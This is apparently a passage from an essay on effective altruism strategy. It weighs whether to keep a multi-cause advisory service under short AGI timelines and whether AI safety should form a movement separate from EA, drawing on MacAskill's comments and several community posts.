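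Short timelines are a much better reason not to keep a multi-cause service running just in case. Suppose an organisation does 100 units of work a year, and keeping the service would take 10 of them each year for five years, or 50 in all. If the organisation closes the service and later needs it, rebuilding would take 200 units, so it should keep the service if the chance of needing it is above 25%. But if AGI is near, the AI work it gives up to keep the service may be worth three times as much as usual. The next table uses invented numbers to show how likely the organisation must be to return to multi-cause work for keeping the service to be worthwhile, assuming that it returns only if AGI is not near.

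| Cost of rebuilding | AI work has its usual value | AI work is worth three times as much if AGI is near |
|---|---|---|
| 200 units | 25% | 50% |
| 500 units | 10% | 25% |

The result depends heavily on how hard it would be to rebuild, which nobody has measured. It also depends on who else keeps the service going. If Probably Good and CEA preserve the advice, courses and contacts, EA keeps most of its ability to change direction even if 80,000 Hours gives up its own.

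### One movement or several

In his comment on the Columbia post, MacAskill also warned, in a much-quoted line, that "AI safety will end up eating EA". He thought this would be a major loss, even though he was very worried about the next five to ten years of AI and wanted far more resources for AI safety. His best guess in August 2023 was that AI safety should have its own movement. Global health and farm animal welfare had movements independent of EA, whereas AI safety had grown up largely inside it. If AI safety had its own groups and conferences, EA would have more room to ask how to do the most good without always giving the same answer.

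By October 2025, AI safety had its own institutions, but MacAskill wrote that it could still feel as if the field was eating EA, because AI safety groups were often displacing EA groups at universities. Separate institutions had not protected EA there, possibly because both kinds of group needed the same few student organisers.

Supporters of separation can point to results on campus. *AI safety field building vs EA CB* (2023), by someone who had spent a year building the AI safety movement, reports that where universities had put serious effort into both kinds of group, the AI safety groups got more engagement, including from students with relevant skills. Harvard and MIT were the main examples. This is some evidence for separation, but it covers the year FTX collapsed, and students who engage may not go on to do useful work.

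Another supporter compared EA to a university. Students learn what they need and then leave to work on the cause they have chosen, and the university is still useful to the next class. On this view, it is healthy for AI safety researchers to stop attending EA events, as long as somebody stays to teach newcomers.

*General support for "General EA"* (2023) defends keeping a single movement and its name. Its author, Arthur, led the team organising an EA conference in New York. He planned to become a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières until an injury prevented it. He now thinks the most important thing he can do is help the arrival of transformative AI go well, and he splits his donations about equally between that work and global health. He doubts reducing animal suffering matters as much as improving human lives, but he is glad to support people who disagree, because he could be wrong and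 wants them to be able to persuade him.

Arthur argues that a shared movement does not directly harm any cause, since donors and workers can still choose which causes to support. This is too strong, because conferences have limited stage time and a scandal in one part of the movement can hurt the others. He also says openly that he values global health partly because its obvious benefits make EA look legitimate, which helps stranger work on existential risk. His openness addresses the honesty problem, but people who work on malaria may not want to lend their reputation to a cause they doubt.

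He believed most members quietly agreed with him and asked them to say so. One commenter thought a large majority of the effective altruists they knew would agree, but admitted their friends might not be typical.

A commenter who replied to MacAskill was happy for people with no interest in EA to build a separate AI safety movement, but thought it "obviously backwards" to protect EA by taking away its money and organisers. This is a strong objection to converting an EA group into an AI safety group, but a weak one to starting an AI safety group with new people.

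Separation would suit AI safety, which has money and employers, and global health, which had both long before EA. It would be harder on small causes such as wild animal welfare, which rely on EA conferences and courses to find supporters. It could also reduce contact between AI safety researchers and people who doubt their priorities, although another commenter expected many of them to keep coming to EA conferences.
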